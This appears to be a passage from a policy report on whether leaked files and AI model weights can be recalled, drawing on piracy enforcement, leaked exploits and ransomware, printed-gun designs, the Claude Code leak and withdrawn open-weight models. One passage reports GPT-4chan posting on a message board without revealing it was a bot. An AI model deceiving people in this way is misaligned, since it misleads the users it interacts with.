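Laws in other countries had a similar effect on sales for a time. A French law that threatened repeat offenders with penalties, including loss of internet access, raised digital music sales by about 25%. In Sweden, a law that made it easier to take file sharers to court raised music sales by 36%, but sales returned to normal after six months, when enforcement had become lax. Research on comparable laws in six countries found no increase in cinema revenue. Such measures were also expensive and unpopular, and governments and copyright owners focused more on websites.

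### Closing and blocking websites

On 19 January 2012 the US government shut down Megaupload, a site where users stored files and shared links to them, and seized its servers. The site had at one point accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) tests whether the shutdown made people buy films by comparing countries where the site had been more and less popular. In December 2011 about 17% of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with under 2% in the United States. If the shutdown increased film sales, they should have risen most in countries like Spain.

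Danaher and Smith studied weekly digital sales and rentals from three major film studios in twelve countries. They estimated that the studios' digital revenue was 6.5% to 8.5% higher over the 18 weeks after the shutdown than it would otherwise have been. The same comparison a year later, when no large site had closed, showed no such pattern. Changes at other storage sites may explain part of the increase, since within days of the raid several had stopped letting users download one another's files. A later study found that the shutdown increased box-office revenue for large films but reduced it for smaller ones, which may have relied on pirates to recommend them.

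The closure of kino.to in Germany in June 2011 was much less successful, even though the site had 79% of the country's market for pirated video streams. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) analysed the web browsing of 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. German visits to piracy sites fell by only 4.5% relative to the other countries, and there was little sign that people switched to legal video. Former kino.to users cut their visits to piracy sites by about 27%, far less than the site's market share would suggest, because they quickly found alternatives. Within six months, a competitor and a new site each had about a third of the market, and 17 others shared the rest.

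News coverage of the raid also increased visits to piracy sites by about 35% among people who had never used kino.to but clicked on articles about its closure. The effect came mainly from articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers had no reason to fear prosecution.

Megaupload stored the films itself, so its closure broke links all over the internet, whereas kino.to only collected links to films that stayed online elsewhere. Building a new list of links was easier than uploading Megaupload's 25 million gigabytes again.

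Many countries block sites instead of closing them, particularly when the servers are abroad. A court orders internet providers not to connect customers who type in a site's name. The site stays online, and people can still reach it through a copy at another address or through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues studied three rounds of blocking in the United Kingdom. Every customer of the main providers faced the same blocks, so they compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with those who had used them little or not at all.

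When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, in 2012, its users moved to other piracy sites or VPNs, with no lasting increase in visits to legal services. After providers blocked 19 more sites in 2013, affected users visited paid streaming services 8% more than they otherwise would have. Blocking another 53 sites in 2014 increased such visits by 7% to 12%. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding and learning to use a new site. A user who loses one site probably already knows another, but may not after losing dozens.

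That explanation is plausible, but legal alternatives also improved between the rounds. Netflix had opened in the United Kingdom only in January 2012, so people who lost The Pirate Bay that spring had fewer good options than those who lost their sites later. The data also cover only three months after each round, so people may have drifted back to pirate sites after that. In absolute terms, the 2014 increase was about one extra visit to a legal service per affected user every four to six months.

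The Megaupload and UK studies both came from a programme at Carnegie Mellon University that receives donations from the Motion Picture Association, the big studios' trade group. Danaher said in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* that the arrangement guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds. The null result for The Pirate Bay somewhat supports his claim, because the film industry is unlikely to have wanted it.

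### From copies to subscriptions and hosted services

While courts were closing websites, many companies began selling access to large libraries for a monthly fee. Services such as Netflix and Spotify were easier to use than most piracy sites. Quintais and Poort (2019) argue in *The Decline of Online Piracy* that such legal services did more than enforcement to reduce copyright infringement. The UK figures fit this view. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues estimated that the 2014 blocks brought legal streaming services 44,000 to 60,000 additional subscribers, or about 2% to 3% of the 1.9 million that Netflix alone gained in the country over the following year.

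Software companies moved to subscriptions too. In 2013 Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, announced that it would offer new versions of its main design programs only by subscription. These programs still run on the customer's computer and check from time to time that the customer has paid. A cracker can remove that check like any other, because the code is on a machine the cracker controls.

Hosted software, such as an online accounting service, is much harder to pirate because the program stays on the company's servers, as a hosted AI model does. Someone who wanted the program itself would have to break into the servers or write a substitute.

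People sometimes write substitutes for server software. The game World of Warcraft must connect to servers run by its publisher, Blizzard, but fans wrote their own server software by working out how the official servers behaved. One fan-run server, Nostalrius, recreated an early version of the game that Blizzard no longer offered and attracted a large following. It closed in 2016 after Blizzard threatened legal action. Three years later, Blizzard released its own version of the early game. Distillation poses a similar problem for companies that host AI models.

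Hosting protects only what a company has never handed over. After Adobe switched Photoshop to subscriptions, people could still use and copy the last version it had sold outright. People can likewise keep using and copying any weights that a developer published before it switched to hosting.

### How much piracy is left?

Piracy remains common despite these efforts. The software industry's trade group, BSA, estimated that 37% of the software installed on personal computers worldwide in 2017 was unlicensed, down from 42% in 2011. MUSO, a company that tracks piracy, counted about 216 billion visits to piracy websites for films, television, music, publishing and software in 2024, about 6% fewer than in 2023.

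Neither figure is precise, and both organisations have a commercial interest in the subject. BSA estimates how much software people have installed, subtracts what companies sold, and treats the remainder as unlicensed, so errors in its surveys carry over into the result. MUSO, which sells anti-piracy services, counts visits to piracy sites, and a visit may lead to several downloads or none.

Estimates of lost money deserve even more caution. BSA valued the unlicensed software of 2017 at $46.3 billion, but that is what the software would have cost, and many users would have gone without it or chosen a free program. The Megaupload case suggests how far such a value can exceed lost sales. Megaupload and its sister site had about 24 million visitors a month in the twelve countries that Danaher and Smith studied. After the shutdown, the three studios gained at most 66,400 digital sales and rentals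 a week, or about one for every 360 former monthly visitors. Other studios and shops must have gained some customers too, but most visitors evidently did not replace each pirated film with a purchase.

### Average users and determined ones

For a film studio, anti-piracy measures succeed if they make piracy slow and irritating enough that some people subscribe instead. The losses come from millions of individual decisions, so each person who switches reduces them a little. Some misuse of AI models works the same way. If many people use a model to write scam messages or make fake nude pictures of acquaintances, the total harm depends heavily on how many people do it, so anything that discourages casual users will help.

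Catastrophic misuse is different because one person or group could cause most of the harm. Suppose that ten groups want to use a model to develop a biological weapon, and that each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

If a takedown stops half of them, the chance falls to about 4.9%. That reduction would be well worth having, but the estimate assumes that a takedown stops people planning a mass killing as readily as it stops people who want to watch a film.

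The UK data give a reason to doubt that. The heaviest users whom Danaher, Hersh and colleagues followed in 2014 had each visited the targeted sites more than 50 times a month before providers blocked them. Including other piracy sites, these users averaged 264 visits a month before the blocks and 78 afterwards, a drop of about 70% but still more than two visits a day. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Effectiveness of Site Blocking as an Anti-Piracy Strategy* acknowledges that technologically sophisticated users can still reach blocked sites. Someone who wants a set of weights needs to get around a block only once, because after that they have the file.

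Blocking also worked best when people had a legal alternative, such as watching much the same films on Netflix for a few pounds a month. Someone who wants help with a weapon has no such alternative if every hosted model refuses, so they have a strong reason to keep looking for a copy of a model that will help.

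## What limited the harm after code and design files leaked?

Copying films costs studios money, but some of the people who copied hacking tools, ransomware and gun designs after they became public used them to hurt others. In the best-known cases, the files stayed available whatever the authorities did. The damage depended largely on whether someone could repair the targets, or find the users and the services those users relied on.

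### EternalBlue and the patch that preceded it

An exploit is software that takes advantage of a flaw in another program, usually to break into a computer. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had an exploit called EternalBlue, which used a flaw in the file-sharing feature of Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue and published it with many similar tools. *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, dates the release to 14 April 2017.

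By then Microsoft had a patch for customers to install. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) dates the patch for EternalBlue and three related exploits to 14 March, a month before the leak. The Shadow Brokers had listed their tools in January, and later press reports said the NSA had realised what it had lost and warned Microsoft. That would explain why Microsoft, which usually credits whoever reports a flaw, named nobody for this one. According to Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), updates had already dealt with nine of the twelve exploits it examined, and the other three did not work on any version of Windows it still supported. Microsoft could therefore make most of the leaked files far less useful, even though the NSA could not get them back.

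The patch protected only the computers whose owners installed it. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak, attackers whom the United States later linked to North Korea released WannaCry, ransomware that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment for the key. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the UK public spending watchdog's inquiry into the effects on the National Health Service (NHS).

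WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of over 19,000. The health service's technology agency had issued critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. The National Audit Office reported that every infected organisation had Windows computers that were unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support. Organisations that could not install the patch could have kept WannaCry out by managing their firewalls properly.

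A weakness in WannaCry limited the damage. Before encrypting a computer, it tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and it stopped if the address answered. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered the address on the day of the attack, and new infections stopped encrypting computers. This was luck as much as defence, and the next large attack had no such weakness.

That attack was NotPetya, on 27 June, 105 days after the patch became available. It looked like ransomware but mainly destroyed data. Its makers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from there through company networks around the world. Besides EternalBlue, it used passwords collected from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could give it access to patched ones on the same network.

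Estimates of the cost vary widely. The head of a security training firm put WannaCry's damage at over $1 billion in the first four days, according to Johnson (2017), *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack*. CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* gave a much higher figure while the attack was still under way. For NotPetya, NetSec.News repeats a common estimate of more than $10 billion without naming its origin. The losses that companies announced are better documented but incomplete. Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review* lists $200 million to $300 million for the shipping company Maersk, $300 million for FedEx and $300 million in one quarter for the drug maker Merck, which expected to lose about as much again in the next. The security firm Cybereason added up such announcements and got $1.2 billion. Even the lowest of these figures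 is a large loss from a flaw that a free update would have closed.

In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, for NotPetya and other attacks. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* put the losses of three of the victims at nearly $1 billion. All six officers lived in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens, so the charges restrict where they can travel but have not put them in prison.

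### The computers that nobody patched

A month after WannaCry, Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, still found 91,081 devices open to the flaw that WannaCry exploited. Its post *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure* also reports that the number of devices carrying DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the same leak, had fallen from about 100,000 to 16,206. In July, a free scanner that administrators could run on their own networks found more than 50,000 vulnerable computers, according to *Eternal Blues scanner allowed to find 50,000 EternalBlue-vulnerable host* (Paganini, 2017). One administrator with 10,000 machines learned that only two still needed the patch.

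Some weaknesses remained for years. The testing firm Lares still listed EternalBlue among the weaknesses it met most often in the winter of 2019–20, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Parting Shots (Q2 2020 Issue)* (2020). In Dark Reading's *EternalBlue Longevity Underscores Patching Problem*, a specialist explained that the exploit had largely stopped working on internet-facing servers but still worked well for attackers already inside a network. Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* reports more detections of WannaCry in the first half of 2019 than of all other ransomware combined. Those detections don't necessarily mean widespread harm, because WannaCry copies itself automatically, so old infections keep producing detections, and a detection means that security software recognised the file, not that anyone lost data.

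Patching is the closest thing to a recall that leaked hacking tools have had. An unpatched computer mainly endangers its owner and the network around it, so each additional patch prevents some harm even if many machines never get one. Deleting one more copy of a leaked file rarely does. Patching also relies on people who want to protect themselves, while a recall needs the cooperation of people who may want to keep the file.

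### Mirai and the devices it hijacked

The devices that Mirai attacked were much harder to patch. Mirai was software for building a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that one person controls. It searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and home routers, and tried a short list of factory-set passwords that many owners had never changed. The operator could then order them all to flood a website with traffic until it stopped working. In September 2016, such an attack on security journalist Brian Krebs's website reached about 620 gigabits per second, one of the largest on record at the time.

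At the end of that month, one of Mirai's creators posted the source code on a hackers' forum. He probably hoped to hide his role, since having the code would prove little once many people had it. Other people were soon running their own versions. Three weeks after the release, on 21 October, one of these botnets flooded Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other services unreachable for hours. In November another variant tried to take over routers in Germany and crashed them, cutting off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. The company filtered the malicious traffic and sent the routers a software update, and most customers were back online within a few days.

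Nobody made a serious attempt to remove Mirai's source code from the internet. Researchers put it on GitHub, the largest code-sharing website, so that others could study and learn to detect it. Police pursued the people who used it. Mirai's three American authors pleaded guilty in 2017 and received probation, partly because they had helped the FBI with other cases. A British court jailed Daniel Kaye, who was behind the German outage, for attacks on a telephone company in Liberia. The creator of Satori, a later variant, went to prison in the United States. Botnet operators are easier to catch than intelligence officers abroad because many are young, live in countries with active police forces and boast about what they have done. But each arrest ended only one person's botnet, and anyone else could build another from the same code.

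Governments also tried to make the devices more secure. Since 2020 California has required makers of connected devices to give each one its own password or make the user set a new one. The United Kingdom banned universal default passwords in April 2024, and manufacturers there must also state how long they will provide security updates. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will apply broader security requirements to connected products from December 2027. Like the rules for new explosives, these laws improve the stock only as people replace old products. That happens eventually because devices such as cameras wear out, even though the code that hijacks them doesn't.

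The new rules block Mirai's original method, but later variants also exploit software flaws, so a unique password no longer fully protects a device. In 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites from such attacks, measured a flood of 29.7 terabits per second from Aisuru, a botnet descended from Mirai. That is nearly fifty times the size of the attack on Krebs. Much of the growth comes from faster home connections and more devices, but Aisuru shows that leaked code can remain useful long after its first targets become harder to attack, if people keep adapting it.

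### Ransomware gangs and the services they need

Ransomware gangs have also suffered leaks. In September 2021 someone who claimed to belong to the Babuk gang published its source code. After the Conti gang declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in early 2022, an insider or infiltrator who sided with Ukraine released its internal messages and then its code. In September 2022 an angry developer leaked LockBit's builder, a program that produces ready-made ransomware with the settings a user chooses.

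New groups quickly used the leaked ransomware tools. Within about a week of the LockBit leak, a gang called Bl00dy was attacking victims with LockBit's builder. Hackers who opposed Russia's invasion of Ukraine turned Conti's code against Russian organisations within weeks. By 2023 the security company SentinelOne had identified ten kinds of ransomware that used Babuk's code to attack a common type of company server. Kaspersky, another security company, found that 312 of the 396 LockBit samples it examined that year came from the leaked builder. Many kept the builder's default settings, which suggests that their users were in a hurry or had little skill.

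The leaks also helped defenders. The leaked Babuk files included keys for some victims, and the antivirus company Avast used them to make a free program that recovered encrypted data. An attacker who later adapted Babuk made the mistake of using the same key for every victim, so after Dutch police arrested him, Avast could extend its program to everyone he had attacked.

The encryption program is also only one part of a ransomware business. A gang has to break into a network, run a website where it threatens to publish stolen data, convince victims that paying will get their files back, negotiate, and collect the ransom without revealing who it is. LockBit provided many of these services to outside criminals, called affiliates, who carried out the attacks and gave it a share of the ransom.

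The British-led Operation Cronos targeted those services in February 2024. Police from ten countries took over LockBit's websites, seized 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and obtained over 1,000 keys to decrypt victims' data. Affiliates who tried to log in found a message saying that the police had their details. In May the authorities named the alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who remains free. LockBit had a new website within a week of the raid, but Britain's National Crime Agency reported that the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and average monthly attacks in the United Kingdom had dropped by 73%.

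The agency was assessing its own operation, and some affiliates joined other gangs. Independent figures are still consistent with its assessment. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware payments worldwide fell by about 35% in 2024, to some $814 million. The collapse of a rival gang and a growing number of victims refusing to pay also contributed. Criminals unconnected with LockBit continued to use the leaked builder, but copying it did not give them the organisation the police had damaged, which had taken years to establish and whose name made victims more likely to pay.

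### Designs for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, founder of the Texas group Defense Distributed, published the design files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The US State Department then ordered him to take them down, saying that putting them online might count as exporting weapons without a licence. Wilson complied, but The Pirate Bay and other sites already had copies.

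The legal dispute lasted most of a decade. Wilson sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated his right to free speech, but failed to get it suspended. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let him publish. Several states went to court, and a federal judge blocked the settlement at the end of July, days after the files had gone back online. Wilson responded by selling the files directly to American customers. In 2020 the government moved most such files to the Commerce Department's export rules, which require a licence to post printer-ready gun designs on the internet. An appeals court allowed the change the following year. These rules can deter a company with an address in Texas, but they do not affect anonymous designers abroad or the copies that people downloaded in 2013.

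The designs have improved. The Liberator was fragile and of little practical use, but in 2020 a designer in Germany released a semi-automatic gun meant for countries where gun parts are hard to buy. Police have since seized examples across Europe, and rebels in Myanmar have fought with them. The 2013 order did nothing to stop this, because later designers did not need Wilson's files.

Governments have had more success controlling printed guns than the files used to make them. In 2014 a Japanese court sentenced a man to two years in prison for making printed guns at home. In the United States, a 2022 rule treats many kits of unfinished gun parts as firearms, so sellers must have a licence, add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2025. American police reported about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and more than 27,000 in 2023, though better reporting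 accounts for some of the rise and many of the guns came from kits, not printers. Some jurisdictions also punish possession of the files. In 2026 legislators in New York, California and Washington proposed requiring printers to detect gun parts and block their production. This would be difficult because a part's shape does not always reveal its purpose and owners can replace a printer's software.

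A printed gun also needs ammunition, and many countries allow its sale only to people with a licence. Neither a leaked design file nor an AI model's help with a physical weapon supplies the materials, which is a reason to keep controls on dangerous materials even after the information is public. Those controls don't protect against harmful products that are themselves files, such as malicious software.

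### Claude Code and the overnight rewrite

In the most recent case, an AI company leaked source code rather than a model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released an update that included a file meant for internal debugging. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), this file pointed to an archive of the program's complete source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. The company called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. It was the second such accident, after a smaller one in February 2025.

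The weights of the Claude models remained secret (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, 2026). The leaked archive did reveal how Claude Code gives the model instructions and tools, along with features Anthropic had not yet launched. The archive contained about 513,000 lines of code in 1,906 files, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code source code leak exploited to spread malware* (2026).

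Security researcher Chaofan Shou announced the discovery on X, and within hours people had put copies on GitHub. Others then made forks, which are copies that GitHub links to the original project. The security company Zscaler found projects with more than 82,000 forks. Anthropic withdrew the faulty update and sent GitHub a DMCA takedown notice.

GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories (project folders). Since *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), its policy has been to disable forks, which are copies of a repository, only if the takedown notice explicitly includes them, as Anthropic's did. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Anthropic claimed that most forks infringed its copyright to the same extent as the original, and GitHub disabled the whole network because it contained more than 100 repositories. Some of the disabled repositories were forks of one that Anthropic itself had made public, and contained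 nothing from the leak. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said that disabling these was unintentional and that the company was working with GitHub to fix it.

Anthropic soon reduced its request to one repository and 96 forks, about 1% of the 8,100 repositories the takedown had reached, some of which it should not have. GitHub's own note, which APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* quotes from a PCMag article, refers to an "entire network of 8.1K repositories", although Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, and Heise's *Claude Code Leak* both describe 8,100 separate notices or requests. Zscaler still found the code in hundreds of public repositories after Anthropic had begun sending notices.

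Meanwhile, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used Codex, OpenAI's rival coding assistant, to rewrite the core of the program in another programming language and published the result, Claw-Code, within hours of the leak. It collected about 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still online when Jenkins wrote about it a month later. Anthropic's notices covered direct copies of the original, and Claw-Code's developers maintain that theirs contains none of Anthropic's code.

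Copyright protects the way a programmer writes a program but not what the program does. A close translation can still infringe, and Jenkins thinks Claw-Code is probably a derivative work, although no court has decided. Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of the original, Claude Code, and American courts do not recognise copyright in works that a machine creates by itself, so Anthropic would have to show that its engineers contributed enough to own the result.

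People have always been able to write substitutes for software they could not copy, as World of Warcraft fans did for Blizzard's servers. This used to take skilled volunteers a long time. Now an AI system can do much of the work overnight, and the rewritten version may spread faster than lawyers can compare it with the original. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that such rewriting kept the leaked code available despite takedowns.

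Weights are harder to rewrite than code, since no one can read trillions of numbers and write different ones that do the same thing. But a holder can quantise or fine-tune a model, which changes the numbers and leaves most of its abilities intact. A website that blocked only exact copies of a banned file would miss both these versions and distilled models.

Criminals offered fake copies of the leaked Claude Code source that installed software for stealing information. Zscaler found one near the top of Google's results for the leaked code. Protecting people from such pages is a better reason for takedowns in this case than trying to make the code secret again. Zscaler also warned that the real code could make it easier for attackers to exploit flaws in Claude Code. Anthropic can fix those flaws with updates, as Microsoft did, but competitors will still know what they learned about its plans.

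The damage seems to have been mainly commercial, because the model, the most valuable part of the product, never left Anthropic's servers. The original program is of limited use without a model, and Anthropic decides who may use Claude. Claw-Code's users, however, can connect it to other companies' models, including open-weight ones.

### Can patching keep up with a model that finds new flaws?

These cases are famous partly because attempts to suppress the files failed. If a company persuades the few recipients of a leaked file to delete it, the public may never hear about the leak, so the record probably makes early containment look less effective than it is. Once a file was widely available, though, the useful measures all targeted something else its users needed, such as a vulnerable computer, a server for collecting ransoms or a supply of cartridges.

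EternalBlue depended on one particular flaw. The exploit does nothing on a computer without that flaw, however many people have a copy. An AI model that can search for flaws does not depend on any single one. Nolan reports that Anthropic considered its Opus models of early 2026 able to find, without human help, zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Kimi K3.1 Pro's result on ExploitBench suggests that open-weight models are gaining this ability. If a maker patches a flaw that Kimi has found, anyone with a copy of the weights can tell Kimi to look for another.

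Defenders can use the same model, however. The maker of a program can run it on the source code before release and repair whatever it finds. How well this works depends on how hard the flaws are to find. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, that each run of the model has a 10% chance of finding any given one, and that the runs are independent. If the maker runs it 50 times and fixes everything it finds, the expected number of flaws left is

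100 × 0.9^50 ≈ 0.5

so an attacker with the same model would usually find nothing. But if the chance is only 0.1% per run, about 95 flaws remain after the maker's 50 runs. An attacker who runs the model 1,000 times can then expect to find

95 × (1 − 0.999^1000) ≈ 60

and may need only one of them. The maker is safe from flaws that are easy for the model to find, but has to search about as persistently as the attacker to be safe from the difficult ones. Large software companies can afford to do that. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may not be able to, and an attacker can also fine-tune the model to search better.

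Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if owners also install patches faster. WannaCry, which people had to build, struck 59 days after a patch was available. Attackers can locate a flaw by comparing the patched program with the old version, and a capable model can speed up that comparison, which leaves owners less time to install the update. Hospitals often have to test updates before installing them on medical equipment, and many cheap cameras never receive any.

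Patching also works only if someone can repair the target. Microsoft could write one fix and send it to every supported Windows computer. If a model helps someone develop a biological weapon, the equivalent of a patch is a vaccine or treatment, which usually takes months or years to develop and then has to reach billions of people.

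## What happened when developers tried to withdraw AI models?

Developers and websites have tried several times to withdraw AI models whose weights were already public. They could remove the official download, but copies remained easy to find. By contrast, when Anthropic withdrew a hosted model in June 2026, all its customers lost access within hours.

### LLaMA and its descendants

Meta offered LLaMA in February 2023 only to researchers and officials whose applications it approved. The model's four sizes total about 235 gigabytes. On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link spread quickly, and someone asked Meta to add it to the official LLaMA page on GitHub. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the leak made LLaMA the most powerful language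 model that the public could download.

Meta sought takedowns from the websites it could identify. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to remove several uploaded copies, and Hugging Face complied. On 20 March a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a DMCA notice about llama-dl, a project containing a script that downloaded the weights from another site. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, the project and all its forks, according to its comment on Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). Anthropic's notice about Claude Code triggered the same rule three years later. The takedown removed a convenient way to get LLaMA but did not affect the torrent, and other copies later appeared on Hugging Face.

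People were already building on the file. By 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, had written a free program that ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop by storing its weights in 4 bits each. On 13 March researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the same small model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions for less than $600. They let the public try it on a website but took the site down about a week later because it was expensive to run and its filters against harmful content were weak. They had also published their training data and code, which other people used with their own copies of LLaMA to make similar models.

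Vicuna, another derivative from that March, was at first released only as the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, which avoided redistributing Meta's file. Users had to add the differences to a copy of LLaMA, so the method was practical only because so many people could get one.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst possible position because the public still had no authorised access, while the model was "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". The approval process no longer kept out anyone willing to ignore it, though many of those people were hobbyists and researchers with no harmful purpose.

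Meta at first defended its approval process. On 18 July 2023, 137 days after the torrent appeared, it released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence, which permitted most commercial use. Meta had talked about "democratizing access" to AI before the leak, so it may have wanted to release a model this way regardless. Once it was giving away a better model, it had little reason to chase copies of LLaMA. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama in its own chatbots with a new model, Muse Spark, but anyone who had downloaded a Llama model could keep using it.

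### Mistral's leaked model

Mistral did not attempt a recall when one of its models leaked. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link soon appeared on 4chan. People who tried it suspected that it came from Mistral, because its answers resembled those of a model that Mistral offered only as a hosted service. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2 for a few customers. On the download page, he suggested only that the uploader might credit Mistral.

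The leaked files were quantised, the largest to about five bits per weight. Users soon converted that file to 16 bits, which does not restore the lost precision but makes fine-tuning easier, and many derivatives followed. Mensch's relaxed response made sense because Mistral regularly published other weights, the leaked model was out of date, and a takedown would have attracted attention without getting the copies back. A company that had lost its main product, or a dangerous model, would have had much more reason to try to recover the copies, but would have been no more able to do so.

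### Developers and hosts who changed their minds

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, released GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, on millions of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He let the model post on the board without revealing that it was a bot, and put the weights on Hugging Face. After protests, Hugging Face restricted downloads and then disabled them.

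GPT-4chan remained available on the Internet Archive and as a torrent, and the instructions for one popular free program for running models linked to both. Even if every copy had been deleted, anyone with suitable hardware could have repeated the fine-tuning, because GPT-J, the collection of posts and Kilcher's code were all public.

On 15 April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published two sizes of WizardLM-2, a language model, and promised a third within days. They removed the models about a day later, explaining that they had forgotten the toxicity test Microsoft required before a release. Other people had already downloaded both models and uploaded them again. Microsoft never restored the official downloads, but the copies stayed on Hugging Face. The third size, which Microsoft had not yet uploaded, never became public.

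The New York company Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used model that makes images from text, on Hugging Face in October 2022 and withdrew it almost two years later. Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power, had asked Hugging Face to take the model down but soon dropped the request. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found links to about 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the source of the model's training images. The researchers recommended that websites stop distributing versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safeguards, where feasible.

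Runway deleted the model's official page in August 2024 without giving a reason, so it is unclear whether the Stanford findings influenced the decision. Programs that downloaded the model from Runway's address stopped working until someone changed the address. A Hugging Face page labeled as a mirror of the deleted one offers the same weights, and many other websites had copies and derivatives.

Runway could not have objected to the mirror on copyright grounds, because its licence gave everyone a permanent and irrevocable right to redistribute the model. The licence also required users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version. This is about as close to a recall clause as a public licence can come, but Runway had no way of knowing who was using which version. GPT-4chan and WizardLM-2 also had irrevocable licences that allowed redistribution.

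### Does anyone own a set of weights?

Even when a developer has not given permission to copy its weights, it may not have the legal right to stop people from copying them. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights are largely not copyrightable because they can be seen as purely functional, and copyright does not cover function. A developer would also face doubt about human authorship, as Anthropic does over Claude Code, because a training program calculates the weights.

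A developer could reply that its engineers chose the training data and methods, much as an editor chooses the poems for an anthology. But an editor's choices are visible in the anthology, whereas no one can see an engineer's decision in a particular weight. No court appears to have decided the question.

Without copyright, a licence can still work as a contract, but a contract binds only the people who make it. Meta could have sued an approved researcher who broke its terms by passing LLaMA on, but someone who found the torrent hadn't agreed to any terms. Henderson and Lemley add that some American courts refuse to enforce even a valid agreement if it forbids copying something that copyright law doesn't protect.

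Developers have hardly tested these rights. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued anyone for damages or an injunction for breaking its terms, although people were openly using image models to make fake nude pictures that the licences prohibited. The San Francisco City Attorney instead sued the operators of websites that made such pictures. Henderson and Lemley suspect that the weakness of the legal case deterred developers. The cost of a lawsuit is not a convincing explanation, because some of these developers are among the world's largest companies.

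Trade-secret law gives a developer a better claim while the weights are still secret. The developer can sue anyone who leaks or steals them, or who receives them knowing they were leaked or stolen. But the weights lose this protection once they are generally known, so the claim is most useful in the first hours or days of a leak.

Takedowns still work on individual websites because the website, not a court, decides whether to remove a file. They can succeed even when the copyright claim is doubtful, provided nobody contests it. In its notice to GitHub, Meta identified its property as "LLaMA" and linked to the blog post announcing it, but did not explain what in the weights copyright protected. GitHub had good reason to comply anyway, and the people whose projects it disabled would have had to risk a lawsuit to contest the takedown.

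Henderson and Lemley do not regret that the licence terms are weak, since strict terms can deter researchers from looking for a model's faults and stop competitors from building on it. They would prefer laws against particular harmful uses, which would also bind people who never accepted a licence.

In November 2025, two European courts ruled on whether model weights contain illegal copies of copyrighted works. The High Court in London ruled against the photo agency Getty Images, holding that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the pictures used in training. A week later, a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. If other courts follow the Munich court, a songwriter might be able to have an open-weight model removed from websites even though its developer could not.

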